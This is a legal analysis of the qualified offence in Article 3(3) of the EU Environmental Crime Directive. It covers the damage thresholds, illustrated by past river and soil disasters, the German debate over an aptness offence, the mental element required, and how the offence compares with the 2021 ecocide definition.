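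Germany already has a comparable tier and would keep it. Under section 330(1) of its criminal code, an intentional offence is normally "especially serious" if the harm it does to a body of water, the soil or a nature reserve is permanent, or takes a long time or extraordinary effort to remove. According to the Bundestag notes, what counts as "a long time" depends on the consequences, so it is shorter for the loss of a drinking-water supply than for a ban on swimming. Because extraordinary effort is enough, the section also covers damage that a very expensive clean-up removes quickly, which the new qualified offence would not cover.

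### Three disasters measured against the threshold

Three past disasters show how demanding the test is. They happened before the directive existed, so nobody could face a charge under laws implementing it. In each case, a prosecutor would also have to prove a base offence and intention, but the comparison below covers only the damage.

In July and August 2022, fish died along roughly 500 kilometres of the Oder, which flows from the Czech Republic through Poland and along part of the Polish-German border. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated that about 360 tonnes of fish died. The immediate cause was a toxin from *Prymnesium parvum*, an alga that normally lives in brackish water. Industrial waste water had made the river salty enough for the alga, and heat and low water levels helped it multiply.

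The damage was widespread on any reading, and a court would almost certainly find it substantial. It is harder to show that it was long-lasting. Fish can return from tributaries and side channels, and stocks began to recover within a few years. Large river mussels, which also died in huge numbers, need longer because they grow and reproduce slowly. The alga remains in the river system and has bloomed again in connected waters. A prosecutor could argue that the mussel losses, or the lasting presence of the alga, make the damage long-lasting. The defence would point to the recovery of the fish, and might well win under the German government's standard of many years or decades.

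The Hungarian disaster of October 2010 was more violent. A reservoir wall at an alumina plant near Ajka collapsed, releasing up to a million cubic metres of red mud, a caustic waste from aluminium production. The mud flooded about 40 square kilometres, killed ten people and ran through the Torna stream into the Marcal river, where officials reported that all the fish had died. Emergency crews added gypsum and acid to neutralise the water, and workers scraped thick layers of mud off the fields. Aquatic life returned to much of the river system within a few years.

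On those facts, the damage to the rivers might not count as long-lasting, so a prosecutor would try to prove destruction instead. It is unclear whether killing every fish in a river destroys the ecosystem. The wording sets no minimum duration for destruction, which favours the prosecution. But under the German notes, destruction requires complete annihilation, and a river that recovers in three years was arguably never annihilated. The ten deaths would not help to prove the qualified offence, because Article 3(3) concerns only the environment. The directive has a separate rule on penalties for base offences that kill people.

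Soil recovers more slowly than water. In April 1998, a dam failed at the Aznalcóllar mine in southern Spain, and acidic water and metal-bearing sludge covered about 4,600 hectares along the Guadiamar river, upstream of the Doñana wetlands. The authorities removed the sludge and much of the topsoil, ended farming on the land and turned it into a nature corridor. Two decades later, soil scientists still found patches with high levels of arsenic and lead where little or nothing grew.

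Patches that stay poisoned for twenty years are long-lasting damage, but they cover a much smaller area than the sludge did. Under Article 3(3), the lasting damage must itself be widespread and substantial. A court would have to decide whether scattered patches across a valley count as widespread, or whether the loss of the farmland was lasting damage to soil quality.

In all three cases, the extent of the damage is fairly easy to prove, but its duration is not. This is in some tension with recital 21, which lists industrial accidents among its examples. If "long-lasting" means decades, even the Ajka spill may not qualify. That is a reason to prefer a shorter period, or to accept that an ecosystem can count as destroyed even if it later recovers.

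### Why a near-catastrophe is not enough

Many base offences cover conduct that "causes or is likely to cause" harm. The qualified offence in Article 3(3) covers only conduct that "causes" it, so it is a result offence, complete only when the stated harm has occurred. An endangerment offence, by contrast, is complete once the conduct creates a danger or is capable of causing harm. The Working Group on the National Criminalisation of Ecocide's *Manual for a National Criminalisation of Ecocide* (2025) is a guide by lawyers and politicians for national legislators. It treats the choice between these two types of offence and the threshold of harm as two of the five building blocks of any ecocide law.

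The rules on attempts reinforce the requirement of a result. Article 4(2) obliges states to punish attempts at sixteen of the twenty base offences but does not mention qualified offences. This omission looks deliberate, because Article 4(1), on incitement and on aiding and abetting, covers both.

Suppose a plant manager orders staff to empty a tank of solvent into a large lake, accepting that this will kill everything in it, and a worker closes the valve in time to save the lake. The manager has attempted a base offence, or completed it if enough solvent escaped to make substantial damage likely. Either way the manager is liable, but because the lake survived, the directive does not require the state to treat the case as a qualified offence, which is the more serious charge.

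National law can close this gap. The German bill sets a minimum sentence of one year for the qualified offence, which makes it a *Verbrechen*, the more serious of the two classes of crime in German law. An attempt at a *Verbrechen* is always punishable, so in Germany the manager could face a charge of attempting the qualified offence. Heger notes that liability would also extend to people who merely agree to commit the offence.

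### The German argument over an offence of mere aptness

The proposed section 330(2) of the German criminal code follows the directive's choice. Someone who intentionally commits a listed environmental crime and thereby causes the catastrophic damage faces one to ten years in prison. Before the legal affairs committee's hearing on 6 July 2026, two of the invited experts argued for a version that would apply earlier.

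Hingst, writing for Stop Ecocide Germany in *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2026), wants the offence to cover conduct that is merely apt to cause the damage. Sina, a senior fellow at the Ecologic Institute in Berlin, asks the legislature to consider this in *Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). Their views are not independent, because Sina wrote a legal opinion on the subject for Stop Ecocide Germany in 2025 and Hingst relies on it.

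Sina compares three designs, which the solvent case can illustrate. A result offence requires the lake to have died. An offence of concrete danger requires the solvent to have put this lake at real risk, so that only chance saved it. An aptness offence requires the release to have been capable of ruining the lake, whether or not it came close to doing so. The court would decide this from the fixed circumstances of the case, with the help of experts if necessary.

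The case for aptness starts from prevention. Punishment cannot bring back an ecosystem that is gone for good, so Hingst argues that the law should step in before the damage occurs. Sina adds that German environmental criminal law generally aims to prevent harm and control risk. This is true, but the base offences already apply before any damage occurs. An aptness version would increase the penalty at that early stage, so its preventive value depends on whether the longer sentence deters people whom five years would not.

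Consistency strengthens the argument. The directive has led the German government to turn most of the base offences into aptness offences. Hingst finds it illogical to do this for ordinary pollution and then demand proof of actual damage for the worst kind. The bill's section 330(2) also requires an ecosystem to be ruined, yet it applies when one person is put in danger of death, or many people in danger of damage to their health, even if nobody is hurt. A legislature may value people more highly than ecosystems, but the rule on endangering people shows that German law does not reserve its heavier penalties for harm that has occurred.

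The proponents' best argument for an aptness offence is that the prosecutor would not have to show which discharge did the damage. Sina explains that it is often impossible to trace environmental damage clearly to one polluter, and an offence of concrete danger has much the same problem. In the Oder, for example, several companies may have added salt to the river, lawfully or unlawfully, and the fish died from an alga that also needed warm, slow water. A prosecutor who had to show that one company's salt caused the disaster would probably fail.

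Aptness would still not solve the whole problem, because one company's salt might not have produced the bloom without everyone else's. The court must then decide whether to judge that company's discharge alone or together with the salt already in the river. If the court judges it alone, each company could say that its own share was harmless. If the court includes the salt already there, a small discharge into a river near its limit might carry up to ten years in prison.

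An aptness offence also raises a concern about legal certainty. The result offence already depends on vague terms, but a court can apply them to actual damage, such as a polluted river that experts have examined. With an aptness offence, the court would have to decide whether damage that never happened would have been widespread, substantial and long-lasting, and whether the ecosystem was valuable enough. A company lawyer would have to make the same judgment in advance. Heger's doubts about the definition of "ecosystem" would be more serious for an aptness offence, although Heger does not discuss one.

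Sina acknowledges that an aptness offence would lower the threshold of liability even further than an offence of concrete danger. It could also make sentences disproportionate, since someone who could have ruined a lake would face the same range of one to ten years as someone who did. The bill allows six months to five years in less serious cases, and a judge could use that range where no damage occurred. But at a large chemical works, almost any serious breach might be capable of causing a catastrophe, so the qualified offence could displace the base offence it is meant to build on.

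Heger's statement can support either side. The argument about luck would apply to catastrophes too, and Heger wants the base offences to follow the aptness model more strictly. But Heger also accepts without criticism that actual damage leads to the heavier penalty under section 330(2), and asks the legislature to offset the new law's wider reach by limiting liability for carelessness to serious cases.

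Sina leaves the choice to politics, since it depends on how one weighs prevention, ease of proof and the point at which punishment should begin. EU law permits any of the three designs. Conduct that caused a catastrophe must have been capable of causing it, so an aptness offence would cover everything Article 3(3) requires and more. A legislature could also keep the result offence and add a separate aptness offence with a lower maximum penalty. This would make proof easier without punishing a near-disaster as severely as a disaster.

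An aptness offence would make less practical difference in Germany than the debate suggests, because a person who accepts that a lake will die can already be guilty of an attempt if it survives. The offence would mainly extend liability to polluters whose contribution to real damage nobody can prove, and to people who know that their conduct could cause a catastrophe but trust that it will not.

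## Intention: what the offender must have known or accepted

Article 3(3) covers only intentional conduct. A manager whose order ruins a lake may therefore be guilty of a qualified offence if they accepted that the lake would die, but may be guilty only of a lesser offence if they trusted that it would survive.

Criminal lawyers distinguish several degrees of fault. In a variation of the solvent tank example, the solvent reaches the lake and leaves it dead for decades.

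- **Direct intent** is wanting the harm. A manager empties the tank in order to ruin the lake's fishery.
- **Knowledge** is being practically certain of the harm without aiming at it. The manager empties the tank to save disposal costs, knowing that the lake will die.
- **Conditional intent**, or *dolus eventualis*, is foreseeing the harm as likely and accepting it without wanting it. The manager leaves a failing valve in place, thinks the lake will probably die, and decides to live with that.
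- **Serious negligence** is an obvious breach of a duty of care by someone who does not accept the harm. The manager skips the yearly inspections for a decade and assumes that all is well.
- **Ordinary negligence** is a lesser lapse. The manager misreads one figure in an inspection report.

EU criminal laws regularly use the word "intentional" without defining it, according to *Positive Fault Requirements in EU Criminal Law* (Rankinen, 2016). When an EU advisory committee asked for a definition in a law on child sexual abuse, the legislators appear to have ignored the request. The articles of the Environmental Crime Directive do not define intention either. Recital 26 leaves the definition to national law, read in light of the Court of Justice's case law, but gives more guidance than usual.

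### Must the offender foresee the catastrophe?

Suppose the manager has staff release a little solvent every night, expecting to kill the fish and plants in the bay around the outlet. Over a summer, the releases kill everything in the lake. The manager intended the discharge and accepted substantial damage, which is enough for the base offence in point (a), but never imagined that the damage would spread to the whole lake.

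In the EUR-Lex text, Article 3(1) requires the "conduct" to be intentional, and Article 3(3) appears to make the offence a qualified one if "such conduct causes" the damage. Neither provision mentions foreseeing the damage.

Recital 26, in the version that the European Parliament approved, suggests instead that the offender's attitude to the damage in Article 3(3) matters. It describes intention as an attitude to a result, first to a person's death and then, with "the same understanding", to that damage. The reference to the damage would have little purpose otherwise. A general principle of criminal law, which Rankinen calls the referential principle, also supports this reading. It requires the mental element to relate to every objective element of the offence. In 2014 Parliament wanted to state this principle in the preamble to a directive on fraud against the EU budget.

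The Working Group on the National Criminalisation of Ecocide finds the directive unclear on whether the required fault concerns the act or its consequences, and urges legislators to specify this. It assumes that the offender must intend the act or know what they are doing, and reads the directive as requiring at least conditional intent for the consequences. That is the safer reading, given recital 26.

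A state may still convict the manager of the qualified offence, because the directive sets only a minimum. Under section 18 of the German criminal code, when a law punishes a crime more heavily because of a particular consequence, negligence about that consequence is enough. If the courts apply this rule to the proposed section 330(2), the manager would be guilty of the German qualified offence as long as the loss of the lake was foreseeable.

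### Accepting the likelihood of damage

Under recital 26, intention "could also cover" an offender who does not want the damage but "accepts the likelihood of causing it". The offender must also act, or fail to act, voluntarily and in violation of "a particular obligation".

The obligation adds little in most cases, since a base offence must be unlawful anyway. It could matter for the metal-plating factory that complied with a manifestly unlawful permit. The prosecutor would need to identify a duty that bound the manager independently of the permit, but an EU emission limit may bind only the authority that issues permits.

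The Court of Justice has used a similar idea of acceptance outside criminal law. In a 2006 judgment on fox snares in Spain, it held that killing a protected animal is "deliberate" under the Habitats Directive if the person at least accepted the possibility of killing it.

Some commentators object that the qualified offence does not cover recklessness, which they say is the usual cause of ecological disasters. Whether they are right depends on how a legal system defines recklessness. In English law, as Rankinen explains, people are reckless if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk. They intend a result only if they act in order to bring it about or, on a somewhat contested extension, if they are virtually certain it will happen. A manager who goes ahead despite thinking that a lake will probably die as a result is reckless in England but does not intend the harm. In Finland the same manager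 acts intentionally, because the criminal code counts a consequence as intended if the offender considered it "quite probable".

The difference comes from how the two systems divide up fault. English law has a middle category between intention and negligence. Finnish law, like other continental systems, has only those two categories, so it has to classify conscious risk-taking as one or the other. Taking a higher risk counts as intention, and taking a lower one counts as negligence.

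The objection is therefore partly right, because conditional intent covers the worst of what English lawyers call recklessness, but not all of it. A manager who knowingly takes a one-in-five chance of killing the lake may well be reckless in England, but probably does not act intentionally in Finland. A German court would look more closely at the manager's attitude, asking whether the manager took the danger seriously and came to terms with it, or genuinely trusted that the lake would survive.

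The directive does not bind England, which is outside the EU, or Ireland, but the problem remains in states that it does bind. Cypriot criminal law derives from English law. French law generally does not treat accepting a risk as intending the harm, and deals separately with people who deliberately breach a particular duty of care or safety. Rankinen also cites a survey by the Court of Justice's research service, which found that many legal systems treat acting recklessly, in the knowledge that damage will probably result, as a form of serious negligence.

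The Working Group warns that a state will fall below the directive's minimum if its concept of intention requires the offender to want the damage or be practically certain of it. This is probably what the legislators meant, but the text supports it less strongly than the warning implies. Recital 26 defers to national law and uses the word "could", and a recital cannot create a duty. To be safe, a state should expressly include conditional intent in the offence. Otherwise the offence may rarely apply, since few companies set out to destroy an ecosystem.

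### Serious negligence and the base offences

Article 3(4) requires states to punish most of the base offences when they are committed with "at least serious negligence". This covers seventeen of the twenty points in full and part of point (r), on invasive species. Building projects without development consent, unlawful ship recycling, and breaches of the general restrictions on invasive species are crimes under the directive only if intentional.

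Article 3(4), on serious negligence, refers only to the list in Article 3(2), so it does not cover the qualified offence. An operator who destroys a lake through serious negligence has therefore committed only a base offence. The damage can count only as an aggravating circumstance, in states that provide for it.

The directive does not define serious negligence. The best guide to its meaning is the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2008) in *Intertanko* (C-308/06). Shipping organisations had challenged a 2005 directive on pollution from ships before the High Court of England and Wales, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. They argued, among other things, that "serious negligence", which the 2005 directive also left undefined, was too unclear for shipowners and crews to know what conduct it covered.

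The Court of Justice rejected the argument. It reasoned that such a standard must cover situations no legislature can list in advance, and that every member state's law already uses the concept of negligence. It defined serious negligence as an unintentional act or omission by which a person commits "a patent breach of the duty of care". The person must have been able to comply with that duty, given their "attributes, knowledge, abilities and individual situation". A chemical engineer who stores two reactive substances side by side may therefore be seriously negligent when a temporary warehouse worker who did the same would not be.

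The judgment concerned ships, but under recital 27 states should take the Court's case law into account, so national courts will probably start from the same definition. They may still apply it differently. Rankinen notes that Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court in *Intertanko*, accepted that the meaning of serious negligence can differ significantly between member states. According to Heger, the corresponding German term is *Leichtfertigkeit*.

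Recital 27 also deals with conduct that nobody performs by accident. A dealer who sells a parrot does so on purpose, but may be grossly careless about whether the species is protected. States need not apply serious negligence to the sale itself, and may instead apply it to elements such as the animal's protected status or the likelihood of damage.

The directive does not cover ordinary negligence. The EU's general policy is to require criminal penalties for carelessness only when it is serious, and only as an exception. National law can be stricter. Section 324(3) of the German criminal code punishes ordinary negligence that causes water pollution. Heger points out that EU law would allow Germany to raise that threshold to *Leichtfertigkeit*, and recommends considering it.

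### One spill, four outcomes

Suppose the solvent tank stands above the lake, and its permit requires yearly inspections and prompt repairs. The cases below differ only in the manager's state of mind. In each, the solvent escapes in breach of the permit, and the damage meets the threshold in Article 3(3).

| The manager's state of mind | Outcome under the directive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the valve, certain that the lake would die | Qualified offence | This is intention even on a narrow definition |
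| Left a failing valve in place, accepting that the lake would probably die | Qualified offence if national law treats conditional intent as intention; otherwise a base offence | Recital 26 allows the wider definition |
| Left the valve in place despite a clear warning, trusting that it would hold | Base offence | Article 3(4) covers serious negligence, but only for base offences |
| Had the valve inspected on time but misread one figure in the report | No crime | The directive does not require states to punish ordinary negligence |

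The second and third managers did the same thing. Each read an engineer's email warning that the valve would probably fail by August and that the solvent would kill the lake, and neither ordered the repair. Having only failed to act does not help them, because recital 7 treats a failure to perform a legal duty like an act where the offence allows. They differ only in what they thought, which neither is likely to have written down.

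A court has to infer the manager's state of mind from the evidence. If a qualified engineer gave a precise warning of a high risk of failure, it is hard for the manager to claim to have trusted the valve. A reply that production could not stop for a repair suggests acceptance. Ordering extra checks or having a barrier built below the tank suggests the manager really believed the lake would survive. In Finland the prosecutor would concentrate on how probable the manager thought the disaster was, so the engineer's estimate might decide the case.

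The manager may have known nothing about the valve when the plant opened. Rankinen reports that, during the negotiations on the 2008 directive, Parliament took the view that courts should judge fault from when offenders learned, or should have learned, the relevant facts, not from when they began the activity. On that view, a manager who lets a slow leak continue after reading the email can act intentionally from then on, even if the leak began innocently.

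Board members are harder to convict. Recital 38 confirms that they can be criminally liable, but only under the same conditions as anyone else. Suppose the directors cut the maintenance budget every year and never asked about the tank. They cannot have accepted the likelihood of something that never crossed their minds, so they have not committed the qualified offence. They may have committed a base offence through serious negligence if supervising the plant's safety was plainly part of their job. If the tank was one of hundreds and they had put a competent manager in charge of it, they may have committed no offence.

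A board that suspected the truth and avoided asking is in a different position. If the chair told the engineers to keep bad news about the tank out of the minutes, a court could infer that the chair knew of the danger and accepted it. A director who had a vague worry and did not pursue it falls between these two cases, and the outcome could easily differ between countries.

Heger recalls an early fear that companies would divide tasks so that nobody was accountable ("organised irresponsibility"), and credits the German courts with stopping this. The company itself may also be liable if poor supervision by its leaders made an employee's offence possible.

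### Are disasters ever intentional?

A common objection to the qualified offence is that hardly anyone intends an environmental disaster, and the Working Group accepts that premise. Polluters rarely aim to cause the damage, which is usually a by-product of making money, so the offence would be close to useless if intention meant only purpose.

The usual reply is that conditional intent covers people who foresaw the disaster and went ahead, while the negligent base offences cover those who should have foreseen it, so together they reach most of the people one would want to punish. This is largely true if the question is only whether an offender faces a criminal charge at all. The main gaps are ordinary negligence, which many people would not want to treat as criminal, and the few base offences that require intention.

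The reply is less convincing about how serious that charge is. No operator wants its dam to fail, so in disasters like those at Ajka and Aznalcóllar a prosecutor would usually have to rely on negligence, and could then charge only a base offence. In a case like the Oder, a company may intentionally discharge too much salt without knowing that the salt could help a toxic alga to bloom. If the intention must cover the catastrophe, that company's managers have not committed the qualified offence either. The qualified offence fits best where there is a record that somebody knew the likely result, as when a company dumps waste illegally for years despite warnings from its own staff.

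This gives managers a reason to avoid learning about risks, because a manager who commissions a frank risk assessment and then ignores it is easier to convict of the qualified offence than one who never commissions it. Liability for serious negligence reduces this advantage, since failing to assess the risk can itself be an obvious breach of duty, but the careless manager still faces only the lesser charge.

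The Working Group suggests that states could go further and require only negligence about the consequences. Prosecutors would not then have to prove what somebody knew at the time, which is difficult when damage appears years later. The group acknowledges that this might make too much conduct criminal, and offers serious negligence as a compromise.

The compromise is easier to defend if the unlawful act must still be intentional. Nobody would then face the heavier charge for an honest mistake, because every offender would have chosen to do something that environmental law forbids. The manager who released solvent every night could be guilty of the qualified offence if they failed to consider an obvious danger to the whole lake. An operator whose dam failed through neglect would face only a base offence, unless the neglect was a deliberate breach of a duty to maintain the dam.

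## What "comparable to ecocide" means in law

The word "ecocide" appears only in recital 21, where the legislators put it in quotation marks and left it undefined. According to the version that the European Parliament approved, the law of certain member states already covers ecocide, and international bodies are discussing it. Under the recital, qualified offences "can encompass" conduct comparable to ecocide, which means only that the two overlap. Bulldozing a small protected meadow, for example, would be a qualified offence but would not resemble ecocide.

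### What a recital can and cannot do

The leading authority on recitals is *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989). A German company had received aid for storing beef, and the authorities sought to recover some of it because part of the beef had gone into storage more than six days after slaughter. The German version of the relevant regulation had a recital stating that it was appropriate to adapt the time limit, but no article that did so. The Court of Justice held that the six-day limit still applied, because a recital may "cast light on the interpretation to be given to a legal rule" but cannot itself be such a rule.

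Later judgments went further. In *Nilsson* (1998), a Swedish criminal court asked about the preamble to a directive on cattle breeding, and the Court answered that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the provisions that follow it. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), a case about export payments for cheese, the Court added that nobody can rely on a preamble to interpret a provision in a way "clearly contrary" to its wording.

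Suppose that illegal dumping poisons the soil of a single farm for a century. Article 3(3) would not cover this damage, because the article requires damage to soil quality to be widespread. A prosecutor could not rely on recital 21 instead, even if many experts would call the dumping ecocide, because a recital cannot remove a condition in the article.

Recital 21 has more influence where the wording is open to interpretation, but it does not always favour the prosecution. The German government relies on the recital's reference to "catastrophic results" to read "long-lasting" strictly. A prosecutor could reply that the same recital compares these offences to ecocide, and that under the best-known definition of ecocide, the test is whether nature can repair the damage. A lake that could not recover naturally would then count as lastingly damaged even if an expensive clean-up could save it.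 This argument is reasonable but not strong, because the recital does not mention that definition.

The rule that a directive cannot by itself create or aggravate criminal liability also limits how national courts interpret their own law. They must normally read it in line with a directive, but in *Criminal proceedings against Arcaro* (1996), which arose from an Italian prosecution linked to rules on cadmium discharges, the Court held that this duty ends where such a reading would create or aggravate criminal liability. Until a state has implemented the directive, a prosecutor there cannot use recital 21 to have ordinary water pollution treated as a more serious offence.

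A state must enact the aggravated offence in Article 3(3), but it may give the offence any name. Article 28, in the EUR-Lex text, requires the national law to refer to the directive, either in the law itself or when the state publishes it, but does not require it to mention ecocide. The state could call the crime "especially serious pollution", for example. A law that covered only the poisoning of rivers would be insufficient even if it called the crime "ecocide", because it would leave out air, soil and protected habitats.

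### The 2021 definition

Most commentators compare the directive with the definition that an Independent Expert Panel of international lawyers drafted for the Stop Ecocide Foundation. The panel intended it as an amendment to the Rome Statute, the treaty under which the International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave crimes. The foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed by someone who knows the acts are substantially likely to cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment".

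Under the definition, damage is severe if it involves very serious harm to any element of the environment. It is widespread if it extends beyond a limited area, crosses a border, or affects an entire ecosystem or species or a large number of people. It is long-term if it is irreversible or if natural recovery cannot repair it within a reasonable time.

"Wanton" is the most ambitious term, because it allows a court to convict someone who has broken no environmental rule. A person acts wantonly if they show reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. The test resembles the one for an existing war crime, quoted in a post on the International Law Blog, which covers attacks whose damage to nature would be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In peacetime, a court would weigh the damage against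 benefits such as jobs, energy or housing.

| | Panel's definition (2021) | Article 3(3) of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful acts | Covered if wanton | Not covered, though a permit obtained by fraud or in manifest breach of the law gives no protection |
| Damage | Severe, and either widespread or long-term | Destruction of certain ecosystems or habitats, or damage that is substantial, widespread and either irreversible or long-lasting |
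| Mental element | Knowledge of a substantial likelihood of the damage | Intention, which national law may define to include accepting the likelihood |
| Danger or actual damage | Danger is enough | The damage must have occurred |
| Structure | Free-standing crime | Aggravated form of a listed offence |
| Peace and war | Both | No special rule for war; depends on a breach of EU-based environmental law |
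| Companies | Not liable, because the ICC tries only individuals | Must be liable |

### Where the directive is narrower

The difference over damage would matter in a case like the Oder. The damage there was also widespread under the panel's definition, so if it was severe too, a prosecutor applying that definition would not have to show how long it lasted.

The panel also defines the environment more broadly. Its definition, in Stop Ecocide's *June 2021* (2021), includes the planet's ice and outer space. A company that filled an orbit with debris might fall within the panel's definition, but its conduct would be hard to fit into Article 3(3).

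The panel's proposed crime is an endangerment offence, so it could cover the manager who ordered staff to empty the solvent tank into the lake, even though a worker closed the valve in time.

The directive's mental element is closer to the panel's than some accounts suggest. Recital 26 allows for *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent, although the International Law Blog states that the directive leaves it out. A difference remains because guilt under the panel's definition depends only on what the person knew, while in Germany the person's attitude to the danger also counts. Someone who knew that a disaster was likely but sincerely trusted that it would not happen might therefore be guilty under the panel's definition but not in Germany.

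Some of these differences follow from the EU's limited powers, and others were political choices. The European Law Institute's *ELI Report on Ecocide* (2023) helps to tell them apart. The institute, an independent body of lawyers, drafted a model EU directive on a crime of ecocide, partly so that Parliament could use its main provisions as amendments to the Environmental Crime Directive, then under negotiation. The model covers conduct "resulting or likely to result" in severe damage that is also long-term or irreversible. The damage need not be widespread, and accepting the risk of it is enough for guilt.

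The model therefore comes closer to the panel's definition on danger, damage and fault, but it still covers only behaviour that EU law has identified as unlawful and dangerous for the environment. Even lawyers who wanted an EU crime called "ecocide" did not try to include lawful but wanton acts. This suggests that the EU could have punished the creation of danger, or dropped the requirement of widespread damage, without leaving the framework of EU environmental law, but that punishing lawful acts would have been a much larger step.

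### Where the directive is wider

The directive differs most clearly from the Rome Statute in how it treats companies. If ecocide were added to the Rome Statute with no other change, the International Criminal Court could convict a chemical company's director but not the company. The directive requires member states to make the company liable too, if someone in a leading position committed the offence for its benefit or if poor supervision by such a person made the offence possible. The International Law Blog cites a European Commission estimate that legal entities are responsible for up to 75% of environmental crimes.

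Protected habitats are another example, because destroying one of any size is enough under Article 3(3). The panel's definition might cover the loss of a small meadow if it were both severe and permanent, but the ICC deals only with the most serious crimes of international concern and would be very unlikely to take the case.

The directive can also cover an offender who wants a disaster but thinks it improbable. Suppose a saboteur illegally pours poison into a reservoir, hoping to kill everything in it but believing the plan has only a one in ten chance of working. If it works, the saboteur has committed an intentional qualified offence. The panel's definition would require the saboteur to know of a "substantial" likelihood of the damage, and one in ten may be too low.

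A state that copied the panel's definition into its criminal code and did nothing else might therefore fail to meet the directive's minimum. It would also have to make companies liable, and make sure the offence covered people who intend to cause a disaster, even an unlikely one, as well as damage to small protected habitats.

The panel's definition covers both war and peace, but the directive is a poor fit for the conduct of a war. It has no exception for armed conflict, but its offences depend on breaches of EU-based environmental law, which mainly regulates civilian activities. The EU's rules on major industrial accidents, for example, exclude military establishments. The directive also does not require states to be held liable as legal persons. A soldier who blew up a chemical plant inside the EU might still commit a base offence.

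### Has the EU criminalised ecocide?

Descriptions of recital 21 tend to make stronger claims than the recital does. Under the recital, qualified offences "can encompass" conduct comparable to ecocide. A summary on the European Parliament's website omits the "can" and has "is therefore comparable to ecocide". According to the International Law Blog, the preamble states that qualified offences "correspond to" the crime of ecocide. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq, above *EU Parliament Votes To Criminalise Environment Crimes Comparable To "Ecocide"* (2024), makes the strongest claim, calling the EU the "first international body to criminalize ecocide".

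Marie Toussaint, the French Green MEP who proposed including the crime of ecocide, makes the fullest case for treating the directive as a recognition of it. In the press kit *Fighting environmental crime and ecocide*, on the day of the political agreement in November 2023, she called the qualified offence "a first fundamental victory" that would punish the gravest environmental crimes more severely, "namely the crime of ecocide". The press kit also describes the conditions of the offence as "virtually identical" to the panel's.

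That description is wrong. The press kit itself quotes the requirement that damage be "widespread and substantial" as well as irreversible or lasting, whereas the panel would accept severe damage that is either widespread or long-term. The agreement also leaves out lawful but wanton acts and acts that only create a danger of damage, both of which the panel would cover. Toussaint's more modest claim, elsewhere in the press kit, that the agreement "lays the foundations" for recognising ecocide in the EU is better supported.

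Other supporters are more careful. Stop Ecocide's *Global Implications of the EU's Environmental Crime Directive* says the law reflects concepts from the panel's definition. UCLA Law's *Environmental Crime Directive*, a page about a legal team that helped the Greens with drafting, says the final text "does not explicitly create a new crime of ecocide". But it attributes the reference to ecocide to "Article 21", which deals with national strategies against environmental crime. The reference is in a recital, which does not bind the member states as an article would. The page also says that comparable conduct will be a serious offence throughout the EU, although the directive does not bind Denmark or Ireland.

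Faure, in *The Creation of an Autonomous Environmental Crime*, writes of a "qualified offence of ecocide", using "ecocide" mostly as a convenient name for Article 3(3) and noting that the Directive's articles do not use the word. *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203* follows the text more closely, referring to two qualified offences "for acts comparable to ecocide", one for each half of Article 3(3).

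Petzsche and Bohn deny that the directive introduces a true international crime. Creating one would, in their view, require a rule of international law, such as an amendment to the Rome Statute or a special convention, and they do not expect one soon. They still consider the provision a significant advance because it recognises that some pollution has systemic and long-term effects and punishes it more severely.

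Much of this disagreement is about the name. Faure does not contradict Petzsche and Bohn, because Faure describes an offence that states must create in national law, while Petzsche and Bohn describe what international law would have to add. Toussaint does not think the directive has created an international crime either. The press kit calls on member states to propose an amendment to the Rome Statute, and on special tribunals to try Vladimir Putin for ecocide in Ukraine, neither of which would be necessary if the directive had created such a crime.

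The difference between the two kinds of crime has practical consequences, though. Crimes under the Rome Statute have no limitation period. For an offence with a maximum sentence of eight years, Article 11 of the directive requires a limitation period of at least five years from the offence, which may be too short if the damage takes a decade to appear. The directive also doesn't require a state to claim jurisdiction unless the case has a link to it, such as an offence or damage on its territory or an offender who is its national. Toussaint regrets that Parliament failed to make states cover offences committed outside the EU on behalf of companies based in them. If a foreign manager working for a European mining company ruins a forest outside the EU, a member state may claim jurisdiction but does not have to.

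The panel's definition and the directive also differ in substance on what makes the conduct criminal. Under the panel's definition, grave environmental destruction can be a crime even where local law allows it, whereas under the directive it makes an existing offence more serious. People who think the essence of ecocide is that no government can authorise it will conclude that the EU has not criminalised ecocide, but those who use the word for environmental destruction on a vast scale can reasonably say that the EU has criminalised some of it. The first view is closer to the panel's text and also explains why the legislators wrote "comparable to".

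The name still matters to campaigners and defendants, because a conviction for ecocide would carry a stigma that a conviction for a "qualified environmental offence" does not. The directive lets national parliaments choose the name. France and Belgium had legislated on offences called ecocide before the directive became law, but the content of those offences differs from the panel's definition.

### A lawful mine and an illegal discharge

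Suppose a company wants to dig an open-cast gravel mine in a valley that contains a large wetland and lies outside the Natura 2000 network. The authority carries out a proper environmental assessment, lawfully grants an exemption from EU water rules, and issues a permit. The mine operates for twelve years, employs ninety people, and follows every condition of the permit, but it permanently destroys the wetland.

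Under the directive, the managers have committed no offence. The damage would easily meet the threshold in Article 3(3), but the mining was lawful, so there is no base offence to aggravate, and Recital 21 cannot supply one. A prosecutor could succeed only by finding a breach, for example if the permit manifestly broke a substantive rule. Under Recital 10, even a lawful permit does not protect its holder from prosecution for breaking a relevant duty that the permit does not cover. If the company killed protected birds without the separate exemption it needed, that could be a base offence. The prosecutor would then have to show that this offence, rather than the lawful digging, destroyed the wetland.

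Under the panel's definition, the same managers might be guilty. They knew the wetland would disappear, so the case would depend on whether they acted wantonly. If other quarries could have supplied the gravel at little extra cost, the damage would look clearly excessive. If the mine produced a metal that hospitals needed and could not get elsewhere, a conviction would be much less likely.

The example shows the appeal of the wanton limb and its main difficulty. Much environmental destruction is legal, and a crime that excludes permitted activity would not cover it. But the court would be repeating a comparison of harms and benefits that a public authority had already made, this time with a prison sentence at stake, and the managers could fairly say that the state had allowed them to dig. The EU legislators were cautious on this point. Recital 10 states that, even when a permit is manifestly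 defective, the duty to ensure that permits are lawful stays with the authorities, not operators.

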